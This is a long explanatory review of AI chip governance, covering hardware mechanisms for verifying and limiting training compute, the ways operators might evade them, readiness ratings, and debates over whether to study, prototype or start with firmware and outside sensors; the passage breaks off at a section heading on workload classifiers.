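# Unanswered technical questions that keep AI chip governance on paper, and whether study or prototypes would answer them sooner

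## What AI chip governance would do, and why most of it is still on paper

AI chip governance is the idea of using the chips that run artificial intelligence to show outsiders what the chips are doing, or to limit it. These are specialised processors, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, that fill large data centres. Their two main jobs are training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to adjust a model's internal numbers until it does well on a large body of data. In inference, the finished model answers requests. Both jobs consist of arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

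Some AI regulations set thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report any model above 10²⁶ FLOP, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. These rules rely on the developer's own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of checking them. Self-reporting may be enough between a company and its own government, which can demand records and punish lies, but it would hardly be enough between rival states, each of which might gain by secretly exceeding an agreed limit.

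Hardware looks like a good place to govern AI because chips, unlike data or algorithms, can't be copied and emailed. Few companies can make advanced chips, and rules could target a tiny share of all chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Rules for those chips could leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

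A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function, built into computing hardware or secured by it, that reports or limits how the hardware is used. It can be in the AI chip itself or in a network card or switch. Some mechanisms would need only a change to the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device, rather than new silicon. All of the proposals involve an operator, who runs the chips and may want to hide what they do, and a verifier, who wants to know what the chips did and has no reason to trust the operator's account.

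### Four things the hardware could do

O'Gara and colleagues sort the main proposals into four kinds. The simplest is compute reporting, in which a chip would measure how much computation it does and issue a signed certificate that a regulator can compare with a threshold. More ambitious versions would also certify what kind of work the chip did, or that the developer had run a particular safety test, without requiring the developer to hand over the model.

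Other mechanisms would show or cap how chips connect to one another. Training a leading model requires many chips to exchange data at very high speed, so the size of a fast-linked group gives some indication of what it could train. In one version, the manufacturer fixes a set of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the set. In another, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its neighbours and links to no more than a permitted number, which a regulator could later adjust. Both versions are weakened because developers can split a training run between groups that share only occasional summaries of what each has learned. O'Gara and colleagues note that a handful of compromised chips could carry those summaries between groups. Ansari adds that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet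 connections, which makes a limit on fast links less effective than it once was.

A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering timed challenges from servers at known places. And it could require a licence to run. The licence would be a small signed file that unlocks a set amount of work. When the allowance runs out, the chip would slow down or stop until the operator obtains another licence. The file would carry a serial number, so that the operator cannot use it twice, and the identity of one chip, so that the operator cannot use it on others. The chip would hold the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, and would use the key to reject forgeries. These techniques are familiar, and Intel already sells processors with features that stay locked until the customer buys a licence. Under the governance proposals, however, an owner might gain much more by breaking the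 lock, and some owners could put greater resources into trying.

All four kinds rely on a meter or an identity, a secret key, and a casing that the owner cannot open undetected. One example of the first kind therefore shows most of what could go wrong with the others.

### One signed report, taken apart

A verifier might receive a statement that a cluster used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training, which is eight times the European threshold and a fifth below the old American one.

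The statement begins as telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself, such as power, temperature and memory use. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. A protected module in each chip signs the readings with a private key it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the readings came from that chip and that nobody has altered them since. A device's signed statement about its own state is called an attestation. It would normally cover the firmware too, since altered firmware could feed the module false readings. The measuring might happen inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor designed to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. Software combines the statements from all the chips into one number for the verifier.

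Suppose the number is false. The operator actually ran 30,000 chips for 10⁷ seconds, about 116 days, with each chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP of training work per second. That comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the American threshold. The operator could hide a third of this total in at least four ways, and the signatures would still check out in each case.

The operator might disguise a third of the training as inference, which would leave the total correct but mislabel part of it. The count itself might also be wrong. The counters on current chips exist for debugging, and the user can reset them, or 10,000 of the chips might be left out of the sum. An operator could open the device and cut the connection between the counter and the signing module, or read out the private key and use it to sign any number on another machine. With help from insiders, the operator could cheat without touching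 the hardware. If whoever controls the firmware signs an update that makes the meter skip every third operation, the chip will accept the update as genuine. If someone at the factory kept copies of the keys, the operator could use them to sign false counts without an update.

So the statement is believable only if somebody classified the work correctly, the counter was accurate, nobody had altered the device, and the signing key and firmware were sound. These are the subject's four open questions, drawn from researchers' lists of unsolved problems. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) ask whether anyone can reliably sort computing work into training, inference and everything else; how to verify compute use with and without trusted execution environments; how secure existing tamper protections are; and how to update governance firmware on a working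 chip without making it vulnerable to attack. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on an August 2024 workshop for specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, raise much the same problems. They also stress that a chip's identity is useless if its owner can read the private key and load it onto a different chip.

Of the four questions, the one about keys and firmware is the most basic, because the others depend on it. An operator who can get firmware signed, or who holds a copy of the key, can fake everything else, however good the meter. Tamper protection depends on the keys because a tamper-responsive device, one that reacts to interference by itself, usually does so by erasing its secrets, which achieves little if a copy exists elsewhere. Counting and classification depend on secure keys and firmware, and also on tamper protection.

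Classification is the one task a verifier can sometimes skip. Training compute cannot exceed total compute, so a trustworthy count of all the work a cluster did sets an upper limit on its training, however that work is labeled. If the limit is below the threshold, the training must be too. But a large AI company serves customers around the clock, and its inference alone would exceed any likely threshold. The verifier would learn very little about that company's training from the limit, so it would depend heavily on the labels.

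The answers can also conflict. Firmware that nobody can change is the safest against a malicious update, but a classifier has to be updated as training methods change. Letting the monitoring part read more of a chip's internal state makes it easier to assess the work, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that each extra reading also gives attackers more to attack and increases the risk of leaking the operator's secrets.

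Even with all four answers, reporting would cover only the chips that report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared work from finding undeclared work. Finding a hidden data centre is the second kind of task, and it falls to inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

### Solved against whom

Whether any of these questions counts as solved depends on who is trying to cheat. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary.

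Commercial actors want to avoid a fee or a reporting duty, and they mostly attack the system's logic rather than its silicon. They modify weakly protected firmware, rearrange their work to fool a classifier, or look for mistakes in how the chip checks licences. Techniques such as signed firmware and secure boot, in which a device starts only if its firmware carries a valid signature, could in principle stop them. Both already exist in some form on high-end AI chips.

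Well-resourced groups outside government, working from a country that doesn't stop them, can go further. With equipment that anyone can buy, they can infer a secret key from tiny variations in a chip's power draw, or disturb the supply voltage while the chip checks a licence so that the check goes wrong.

States have laboratories that can strip a chip down, probe its wiring and re-route individual connections with a focused beam of ions. No proposed design would reliably keep them out, so Ansari asks only that a mechanism be tamper-evident against a state, meaning that an inspector can see afterwards that someone interfered. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which cannot physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material but has a fair chance of noticing. Ansari also argues that even a state could not sensibly alter thousands of chips one at a time in a laboratory.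 Against the first two kinds of adversary, Ansari considers a mechanism good enough if cheating costs more than complying.

This standard is sensible, with two reservations. A few altered chips can be enough for some purposes, such as carrying training updates between supposedly separate groups. And evidence of tampering only deters someone who minds being caught. O'Gara and colleagues use a different scheme, borrowed from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, which sorts adversaries by attitude: those who will spend little and fear discovery, those who will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, and those who don't care about being discovered. A tamper-evident seal deters the first two. If a government has decided to leave an agreement, a broken seal warns the other side but doesn't stop the chips from computing.

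Ansari's larger worry about states is the supply chain. A backdoor that a state inserts during design, manufacturing or packaging would be present in every chip of a production run, and sealing the chips afterwards, however carefully, would not help. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the defences against such backdoors and concluded that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend layers of checks, with the heaviest reserved for the chips where a successful attack would matter most.

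### How ready the mechanisms are

Policy papers tend to discuss all of these ideas as though they were equally available. Ansari tries to separate them in a taxonomy dated April 2026. It covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. These include much besides chip functions, such as export controls and site inspections. Ansari gives each mechanism one of four ratings, adapted from technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale engineers use to grade how close an invention is to regular use.

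| Rating | Readiness level | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, power metering, site inspections, workload classification with a cooperative operator |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, software-based location checks, workload classification against an evasive operator |
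| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, with no working prototype | On-chip FLOP counting, proof of training, hardware off-switches, attestation that can withstand a state |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only when several parties sign, on-chip limits on networking |

The main finding is that the tools a treaty between rivals would rely on are less developed than those a domestic regulator can use. A domestic regulator can do much of its work with billing records and identity checks on cloud customers. A treaty would rely on counting FLOP on the chip, proof of training (records from a training run that a verifier can replay in part), and off-switches in the hardware, all of which are in the "requires R&D" row. Reports and articles describe on-chip counting and off-switches, but Ansari found no working prototype of either. Proof of training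 is slightly further along than its row suggests. Hengrui Jia and colleagues demonstrated an early scheme in 2021, but by Ansari's account the existing schemes are not provably secure, and no production system can handle the largest training runs.

The mismatch is partial. Ansari rates physical inspection and power monitoring as well suited to a treaty and available now. These methods provide only coarse information. An inspector can count racks and an electricity meter can show that a building is busy, but neither can distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

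The individual ratings are open to question. Ansari assigned them alone from published literature, using the most advanced publicly documented state and taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. No panel of engineers reviewed them, and Ansari acknowledges that secret work inside companies or governments could be further along. Several ratings also rest on sources that were two years old when the taxonomy appeared. The "deployable" rating for workload classification relies on a 2024 report by Lennart Heim and colleagues on cloud providers, which gave 95% accuracy in recognising AI training across ten model designs, in settings where nobody was trying to hide it. Ansari found no systematic test against deliberate evasion, so the "near-term" rating for the adversarial version looks generous. The entries on chip counters and hardware licences draw heavily on a 2024 report from the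 research organisation RAND, and the estimate of development time for on-chip mechanisms comes from the 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers.

The rating for trusted execution environments may instead be too low. Ansari marks them down because those on AI chips could not yet span several GPUs, while a large training run needs thousands. That limit applies to the H100 generation, and Nvidia had already indicated that a later generation would remove it, so the rating is best read as applying to older hardware. The verdict on FLOP counting is better supported. Ansari reports that, as of April 2026, nobody had fabricated either of the two designs that the taxonomy treats as starting points, or tested them against physical attack.

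### What the newer lists changed

The four questions come from lists dated 2025 but based on work done in 2024, and researchers have since published other lists. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) names three major works that set out the open problems in checking compliance with AI agreements. Two of them, the report by Baker and colleagues and *Verification for International AI Governance*, appeared in 2025. The latter has chapters on hardware-enabled mechanisms and on whether anyone can verify the hardware itself.

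The newer work covers most of the same problems but ranks them differently. Baker and colleagues still list tamper-proof enclosures, secure chip features and estimating how much computing a cluster did among the challenges, and they add comparing a finished chip with its published design. But they now treat workload classification as a supplement, because knowing that a cluster was training something is too coarse to show whether it followed the rules. They also look beyond the chip to devices on the network cables and sensors that measure power from outside.

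Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would record a cryptographic fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint. The design needs no processor that both sides trust, so it avoids some of the hardest problems with keys and factories, but it assumes that somebody physically watches the building for hidden connections. It aims to make the results of secret work hard to get out of the data centre, but does not directly prevent the work itself.

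Most of this is still on paper, partly because the problem is unusual for the security engineers best qualified to solve it. They can usually trust somebody, whether the chip's designer, its manufacturer or the cloud company. In the cases that matter for a treaty, all of them might be working together against the verifier on their government's orders. Baker and colleagues found that the challenges on their list had mostly received little or no work as of early 2025, and several of the security experts they interviewed said the scenarios were very different from the ones they normally defend against.

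Money and people have also been scarce. The exceptions Baker and colleagues cite are $4.1 million in 2024 grants for flexHEG, a design that joins a monitoring processor to a secure enclosure, and a further $2–10 million expected for hardware-enabled mechanisms in general, announced in 2025. An undated forum post, *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes a workshop, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, where about 40 people met to draw up roadmaps for the whole field of AI verification.

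## Three views on what to do next

Researchers in this field mostly agree on which technical questions are open but disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some think research should come before any push to get mechanisms into chips or laws. Others think a public programme should build working hardware as soon as possible. A third group thinks governments can start with firmware, counters that chips already have, and sensors outside the chip, and leave new silicon for later.

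Some researchers appear under more than one of these views. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a licensing scheme that needs only a firmware update. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argued for a new processor and a sealed enclosure. Gabriel Kulp, first author of the 2024 RAND report on chip mechanisms, also co-wrote a paper with O'Gara and colleagues that lists unsolved problems and one with Baker and colleagues that argues for outside sensors. The disagreement is mostly over which kind of work to fund next and how much to promise before it is finished.

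### Study first

Lennart Heim, another of Baker's co-authors, has urged people to temper their enthusiasm for these mechanisms and warned against advocating or implementing them prematurely. He does not oppose the work itself, and co-wrote a report that calls for research money, pilot programmes and red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. On this view, the danger is that a government will require a mechanism, or a chipmaker will build one in, before anybody knows whether it works against an owner trying to defeat it.

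Existing security features give some reason for caution. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders who try to infer secrets, take over programs or steal designs. A governance mechanism has to withstand attacks by the user. Unlike a remote attacker, the user can open the chip, control its power supply and temperature, and ruin a few hundred chips while learning how to defeat the rest. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how well secure boot, the signature check when a device starts, would hold up in those conditions.

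Consumer electronics offer a partial precedent. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for proposals, cites two products that already restrict their owners. These are iPhones, which are designed to block apps from outside Apple's store, and some Nvidia graphics processors, which slow down when they mine cryptocurrency. People routinely broke the iPhone's restrictions in the early to mid-2010s, but Baker and colleagues cite evidence that publicly known methods now work only on phones whose operating system is several years out of date. So restrictions built into hardware can become much harder to break, but Apple had several generations of phones in which to improve them, and a treaty might not survive that many failed versions.

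Other products have a worse record. Baker and colleagues describe how, in 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's trusted execution environments and related security hardware. When Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025, Nvidia had no standing reward scheme for outsiders who report flaws. Companies that did have one rarely offered more than $100,000, though a working attack on a treaty mechanism could be worth far more.

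Mistakes also last longer in hardware. A company can patch a faulty program overnight, and it can patch some firmware, but it can't patch a circuit or firmware in read-only memory. If the security feature is part of the AI chip, replacing the feature means replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues put the cost of 4 million H100s at $120 billion, or $30,000 each. The real loss would probably be smaller, since older chips keep some value for work that nobody needs to verify, and operators buy new ones every few years anyway. But after a serious mistake, governments would have to choose between paying much of that sum and relying on a mechanism that the other side may know how to defeat.

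It isn't clear what the mechanism should check, either. Baker and colleagues point out that even if a verifier could prove that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, somebody would still have to show that such a limit reduces the risk in question. A chipmaker that settles on a design too early may build a feature that accurately measures the wrong quantity. The feature could also remain in chips after the reasons for it are gone. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much power over chips could hinder legitimate business or infringe on personal freedoms. It is easier to leave such a power out of a design than to remove it from chips in use.

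Study can at least show which problems matter most. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to separate the fixable gaps in today's trusted execution environments from the fundamental ones. Its author thinks the biggest problem is hardware auditability, which is roughly whether an outsider can check that a chip is what its maker claims. If so, a programme that began by building a faster monitoring processor would be starting with a less important problem.

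Much of the evidence for caution came from finished products, such as the Intel module that the student broke. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products, so a survey of published work can miss flaws that a few weeks of attacks would expose. Research in this field therefore has to include some building. The case for studying first is a much stronger argument against shipping a mechanism than against building prototypes.

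### Build now

Those who want hardware soon start with what an agreement between rivals would need. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, argues that effective safety rules depend on an assurance that no credible effort could flout them. Without it, the memo predicts, governments will worry mainly about who will release more powerful systems sooner. Current chips can't provide this assurance, and studying them further won't change that.

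The proposed remedy is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which Petrie and colleagues described in detail in 2025. A sealed enclosure would hold each AI chip, its memory and an auxiliary processor called the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside, where it could read the data and instructions passing in either direction. It could also read some of the chip's internal state, and encrypt and sign whatever leaves.

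Suppose an operator wants to prove that a training run used less than an agreed number of FLOP. Each guarantee processor would record what its own chip did and sign the record. The processors would combine their records over secure links, and the verifier would receive only a signed statement that the run stayed below the limit. The operator would not have to reveal the exact figure, the code or the data.

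If somebody tampered with the enclosure, a detection circuit would erase the secrets on both processors, including the key that signs the records. In a stricter version, it would also blow many microscopic fuses on the AI chip, permanently disabling it. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

The design is flexible because the rules are in firmware, which authorised parties can replace. Those parties could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments. In one arrangement, the guarantee processor would block the AI chip unless it received an update every three months. Replaceable firmware partly addresses the worry about building the wrong rule into silicon, since the silicon would only have to hold a general-purpose processor and governments could settle the rule later. But an update can't repair a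 weak enclosure or close a route that lets data bypass the processor.

In *Part II* of the same series, Petrie and Aarne (2025) deal with that route by proposing an interlock, which places the guarantee processor directly on the path that the AI chip's data must take. The guarantee processor handles the data itself instead of relying on the chip's report, so the verifier doesn't need to trust the chip's internal workings. A promising place for it is the network interface controller, the component that connects a chip to the rest of its cluster. Companies other than the chip's designer may be able to make a modified controller, so the plan would not depend entirely on Nvidia.

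Ansari found no published work on how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne guess that a tolerable cost increase might be 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required the system and 20% if it had high-level backing. A prototype could show whether an interlock can stay within these limits, but a report probably couldn't.

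Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of flexHEG is feasible. They concede that early versions may need weaker security and simpler rules, but they want concerted development to begin as soon as possible. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that measures a chip's power from outside, which is a small part of the full design. An undated forum post, *Can hardware save us from software*, records a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024, but its author knew of no active flexHEG projects when writing it.

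The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has published an essay proposing a three-year public programme at around $30 million. Its authors wrote in a personal capacity. The programme would aim for a prototype at readiness level 5–6, meaning one that works in a realistic setting, and industry would then complete the development. Ansari places the comparable mechanisms at level 2–3.

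The programme could copy DARPA, the American defence research agency, and pay several teams to compete. Or it could be a focused research organisation, typically a non-profit with a single team and a deadline. The essay argues against separate academic grants because the results would probably be slow and have little relevance to the hardware that leading companies use. It also predicts that companies won't do the work unprompted, since none has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives. In December 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) suggested that the US Commerce Department create an incentive by defining a set of security and governance features and exempting chips that have them from new export restrictions.

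The IFP essay also calls for the work to be done in the open, so that outsiders can test the design and come to trust it. An interview by Baker and colleagues supports this view. The expert described a hardware security laboratory that does 90% of its red teaming on open-source systems, because these are easier to study and their makers are more willing to change them.

### How long new silicon takes

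The case for starting now depends heavily on how slowly new hardware spreads. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding flexHEG to all leading AI chip designs would take one to four years. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but some sources say a major change takes three years from design to rollout. Chips without the mechanism would then have to drop out of use in frontier development. Drawing on an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take 2.7 to 3.9 years from the launch of the new generation. By these estimates, the two stages together would take 3.7 to 7.9 years.

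The count begins when a chipmaker starts serious work, so for one that started in December 2026 it would end somewhere between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies were planning enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030 and might still use them for AI development afterwards. A chipmaker starting now would have its first suitable chips at the end of 2027 at the earliest, so integrated hardware will miss most of that construction. The IFP programme could lengthen the total to between 6.7 and 10.9 years if chipmakers waited three years for the prototype before beginning their own designs. The essay proposes involving chipmakers throughout, which should save some of that time.

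The estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years depends on how fast the stock of chips grows, because new chips outnumber the old ones long before the old ones wear out. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total stock grew at that rate and every new chip had the mechanism, older chips would supply about 8% of all AI computing after 2.7 years and 3% after 3.9. The estimate therefore still looks reasonable, but Petrie and Aarne warn that slower growth would lengthen it. If the stock grew by only 50% a year, the older chips' share would take about six years to fall to 8% and nearly nine to fall to 3%.

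Even then, the older chips would still exist. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a substantial transition period in which a significant fraction of the world's computing power stays outside any hardware regime. The training run in the earlier example crossed 10²⁶ FLOP using 30,000 chips for 116 days. By one estimate, Nvidia was to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so 2% of that year's shipments would be enough for such a run. Waiting for old chips to be outclassed works for rules about the most advanced models, if those models keep needing more computing power, but it is much less effective for a rule with a fixed threshold.

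Ansari argues that the time left to impose a mechanism on chipmakers is shrinking and is about as long as the time needed to develop one, so a government that waits for a settled design may find that it can no longer impose it. Ansari makes a similar calculation using estimates from the 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers: 18 months to four years for development and another four years for deployment, or five and a half to eight years in all. The supply chain has to stay narrow enough to govern throughout that time. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made the relevant advanced chips, and three companies dominated production: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. While production stays this concentrated, a few firms could put a mechanism into nearly every relevant chip, but once other countries can make their own, someone will be able to supply chips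 without it.

This is a good reason to hurry but a weaker reason to choose integrated silicon. If the window closes in five years, a design that takes eight will be too late. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of changing an AI chip, three of which are faster than integrated silicon.

| Type of change | What it involves | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | A guarantee processor on the AI chip or its circuit board | Best security and best access to data | Slowest; needs the chip's designer; cannot go on existing chips |
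| Retrofitted hardware | A new part added to an existing machine, or swapped for an old one | Works with chips already sold | Easier for an attacker to disconnect |
| Firmware | A signed update to components already there | Fast, and the signals stay inside the chip | Limited by the chip's existing security; the component's maker usually has to help |
| Software | A monitoring program on the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips | Outsiders can write it without the chip's designer | Easier to modify or replace than firmware |

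Supporters of new hardware tend to favour retrofitting as a compromise. A guarantee processor might plug into a spare slot in a server. Some of Nvidia's large systems have eight slots per tray, and customers may not be using all of them. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read an AI chip's memory directly, but the current trusted execution environment blocks that kind of access. An operator might also be able to feed the added device false data, because the signal passes through several other components on the way.

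### Start with what exists

Unlike new silicon, firmware, software and outside sensors could cover chips that companies have already bought. By Ansari's account, Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed in 2024 to build on the H100's existing counters with extra logic that would cap a count at a level set by a licence. A chip whose licence had run out would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Ansari rates this as the cheapest form of on-chip metering and the weakest against an adversary.

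Petrie's design is a more detailed attempt to rely on firmware alone. It meters clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work, which all AI chips can count. The firmware doesn't have to distinguish training from inference, because the aim is only to switch chips on or off. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days at 2 billion cycles a second. The firmware checks for an unused licence whenever the chip starts up or an allowance runs out.

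An owner might try to avoid the scheme by reinstalling older firmware, which carries a genuine signature. The H100's rollback protection guards against this by storing the lowest acceptable version number in memory that can only count upwards. Petrie would use the same sort of memory to keep track of used licences, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence took one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a working life of five years would need licences that last about 18 days. Longer licences would mean fewer renewals, but the chips would take longer to stop if a regulator ceased issuing licences in an emergency.

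Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months. In the best case, the scheme could reach both new chips and those already sold within a year. These rough figures cover only the engineering. The H100 runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, so outsiders could not deploy the update without the company's help.

The obvious weakness is physical attack. Petrie accepts this but argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Relying on that seems reasonable against smugglers, but not against a government with its own laboratories. Petrie treats firmware as a first step, which a more secure hardware version could follow in two to four years. The hardware version could accept licences in the same format, so regulators would already have their procedures in place. The January 2024 CNAS report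 by Aarne, Fist and Withers describes a similar progression, with tamper-evident devices as the next step and full tamper-proofing as a goal for later generations of chips.

Software has already had some practical use. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues report that the pilot used trusted execution environments to run safety evaluations confidentially. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on software that would give a credible record of how a developer trained a model. These projects depend on the hardware security of today's chips, which Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers to be able to break.

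Because of that expectation, Baker and colleagues are interested in devices outside the chip. A chipmaker has to trade security against speed and release dates, and one hardware expert told them it was "very difficult" to persuade companies to give up performance. Separate monitoring devices avoid much of this conflict. They can be simple and can come from a supplier the verifier trusts, and a fault in one doesn't require replacing a $30,000 processor.

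In one version, the operator declares what a cluster did, and sensors record how much power it drew. Trusted chips then rerun random pieces of the declared work to check the claimed results. The verifier also estimates how much power all the declared work should have needed. If that estimate is only 70% of what the sensors measured, the operator would need to explain the other 30%. Another version uses network taps, which record a random sample of the data passing between machines.

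The operator also has reason to distrust these devices, since a sensor could hide a spying tool. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, open designs, take random samples apart and physically limit what the devices can transmit. FlexHEG is close to this approach, but Baker and colleagues class its newer form as a network tap, and a guarantee processor in a replacement network controller could reasonably fit either category.

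Outside devices also have serious limits. They must infer what a chip is doing, so their results are imprecise. High accuracy might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per server rack would be far cheaper but leave more room for error. Network taps are useless on encrypted data unless somebody shares the key. A tap that sees all the traffic between chips would also require changes to proprietary hardware next to the chip.

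Baker and colleagues think this imprecision is most tolerable early in an agreement. As the total supply of computing power grows and developers learn to do more with less of it, the same undeclared fraction of a cluster can produce a more capable model. Outside sensors would therefore be most useful in the years before new chips could be ready, which suggests developing both sensors and chips rather than choosing between them.

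### Where the views part

People disagree partly because they have different adversaries in mind. A firmware licence that stops most smuggled chips from working would be a success for export controls, even if a few laboratories could defeat it. A treaty between rival states needs much stronger security, and how strong depends on what the treaty promises. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verifying what chips have done, as long as nobody could tamper with many of them undetected. Guaranteeing how chips will be used in future requires a device that disables the chip before an attacker gets through the enclosure.

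The consequences of getting a design wrong also vary widely. A bad firmware release can be replaced with another, though that wouldn't undo whatever people did with their chips in the meantime. A bad integrated design affects a generation of hardware, and its replacement would need another 3.7 to 7.9 years to take over. A failed prototype does far less damage, because nobody has to rely on it. If the IFP programme failed, the loss would be one four-thousandth of the $120 billion in the replacement example.

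Views about timing are harder to reconcile, because demand for a mechanism could arrive suddenly. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to deep and fairly quick international cooperation. If a similar AI shock came in the next two years, governments would have to use firmware, outside sensors, inspectors and whistleblowers. If it came in ten years, integrated hardware could be in place, but only if work had begun well before the demand. O'Gara and colleagues also think researchers should create tools before governments decide whether to use them. They favour retrofits because the stock of chips without any mechanism grows with every delay.

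Careful reasoning can find a gap in a licensing protocol or work out who should have to approve an update, but it cannot show how much an interlock slows a chip or whether a skilled attacker can get a key out of a particular device. Other questions already have answers that aren't public, and Nvidia could supply some of them faster than any study or prototype. Petrie, for example, had to infer the H100's security features from a product brief and could not tell how much of its protected memory was free.

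## Telling what a chip is running

Workload classification means inferring from measurements what kind of work a chip is doing. Until recently, nobody knew how often it would fail against an operator trying to hide its work. In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-positive rate (the share of innocent work that a detector wrongly flags) for detecting training from power use. By late November, researchers had published error rates from three experiments on real chips and one simulation of a whole data centre.

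### Why training leaves a pattern

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training repeats a three-part step many times. In the forward pass, the model predicts each token in a batch of text from the ones before it. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how a small change to each of the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, would affect the prediction errors. In the optimiser update, the chip changes the parameters to reduce those errors. Inference needs only the forward pass.

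The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this as a physical limit on how well training can be hidden, because an operator can shift the energy use around or train less but can't leave out the backward pass. The limit is real but hard to use. A verifier who doesn't know how much text a chip processed can't tell, from total energy use alone, whether it was training or running inference on three times as much text. A detector therefore has to rely mainly on how the telemetry readings change over time.

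Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimiser update did more than anything else to make training stand out in their recordings. The update moves a lot of data in and out of memory but does little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw briefly drops. Rahman and Tajdari's detector takes account of patterns in memory use, including how quickly memory fills in the first 30 seconds and how closely memory use rises and falls with power.

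Inference has two phases, and the first, prefill, is harder to tell apart from training. During prefill, the chip reads the user's whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy, much as training does. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and the speed of its memory limits how fast it can do so. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100, nearly all of them forms of inference, and measured how many operations each performed for every byte it moved to or from memory. About 35% fell within the range for training, so a single reading of this ratio would not be enough to identify training.

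When many chips train a model together, their power use follows a cycle that a single chip's doesn't. Each chip works on its own share of the data, and then they all exchange results before the next step. Power is high while they calculate and lower while they communicate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) draws on published measurements in which this cycle repeats about once a second, calculation takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange.

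The swings are easy to see from a distance because they happen together. The combined swing of 10,000 chips in step is 10,000 times that of one chip, but only about 100 times that of one chip if they fluctuate independently, because most of the ups and downs cancel. Chips that serve customers are closer to the independent case, since requests arrive and finish at different times.

### Fitting a classifier to examples

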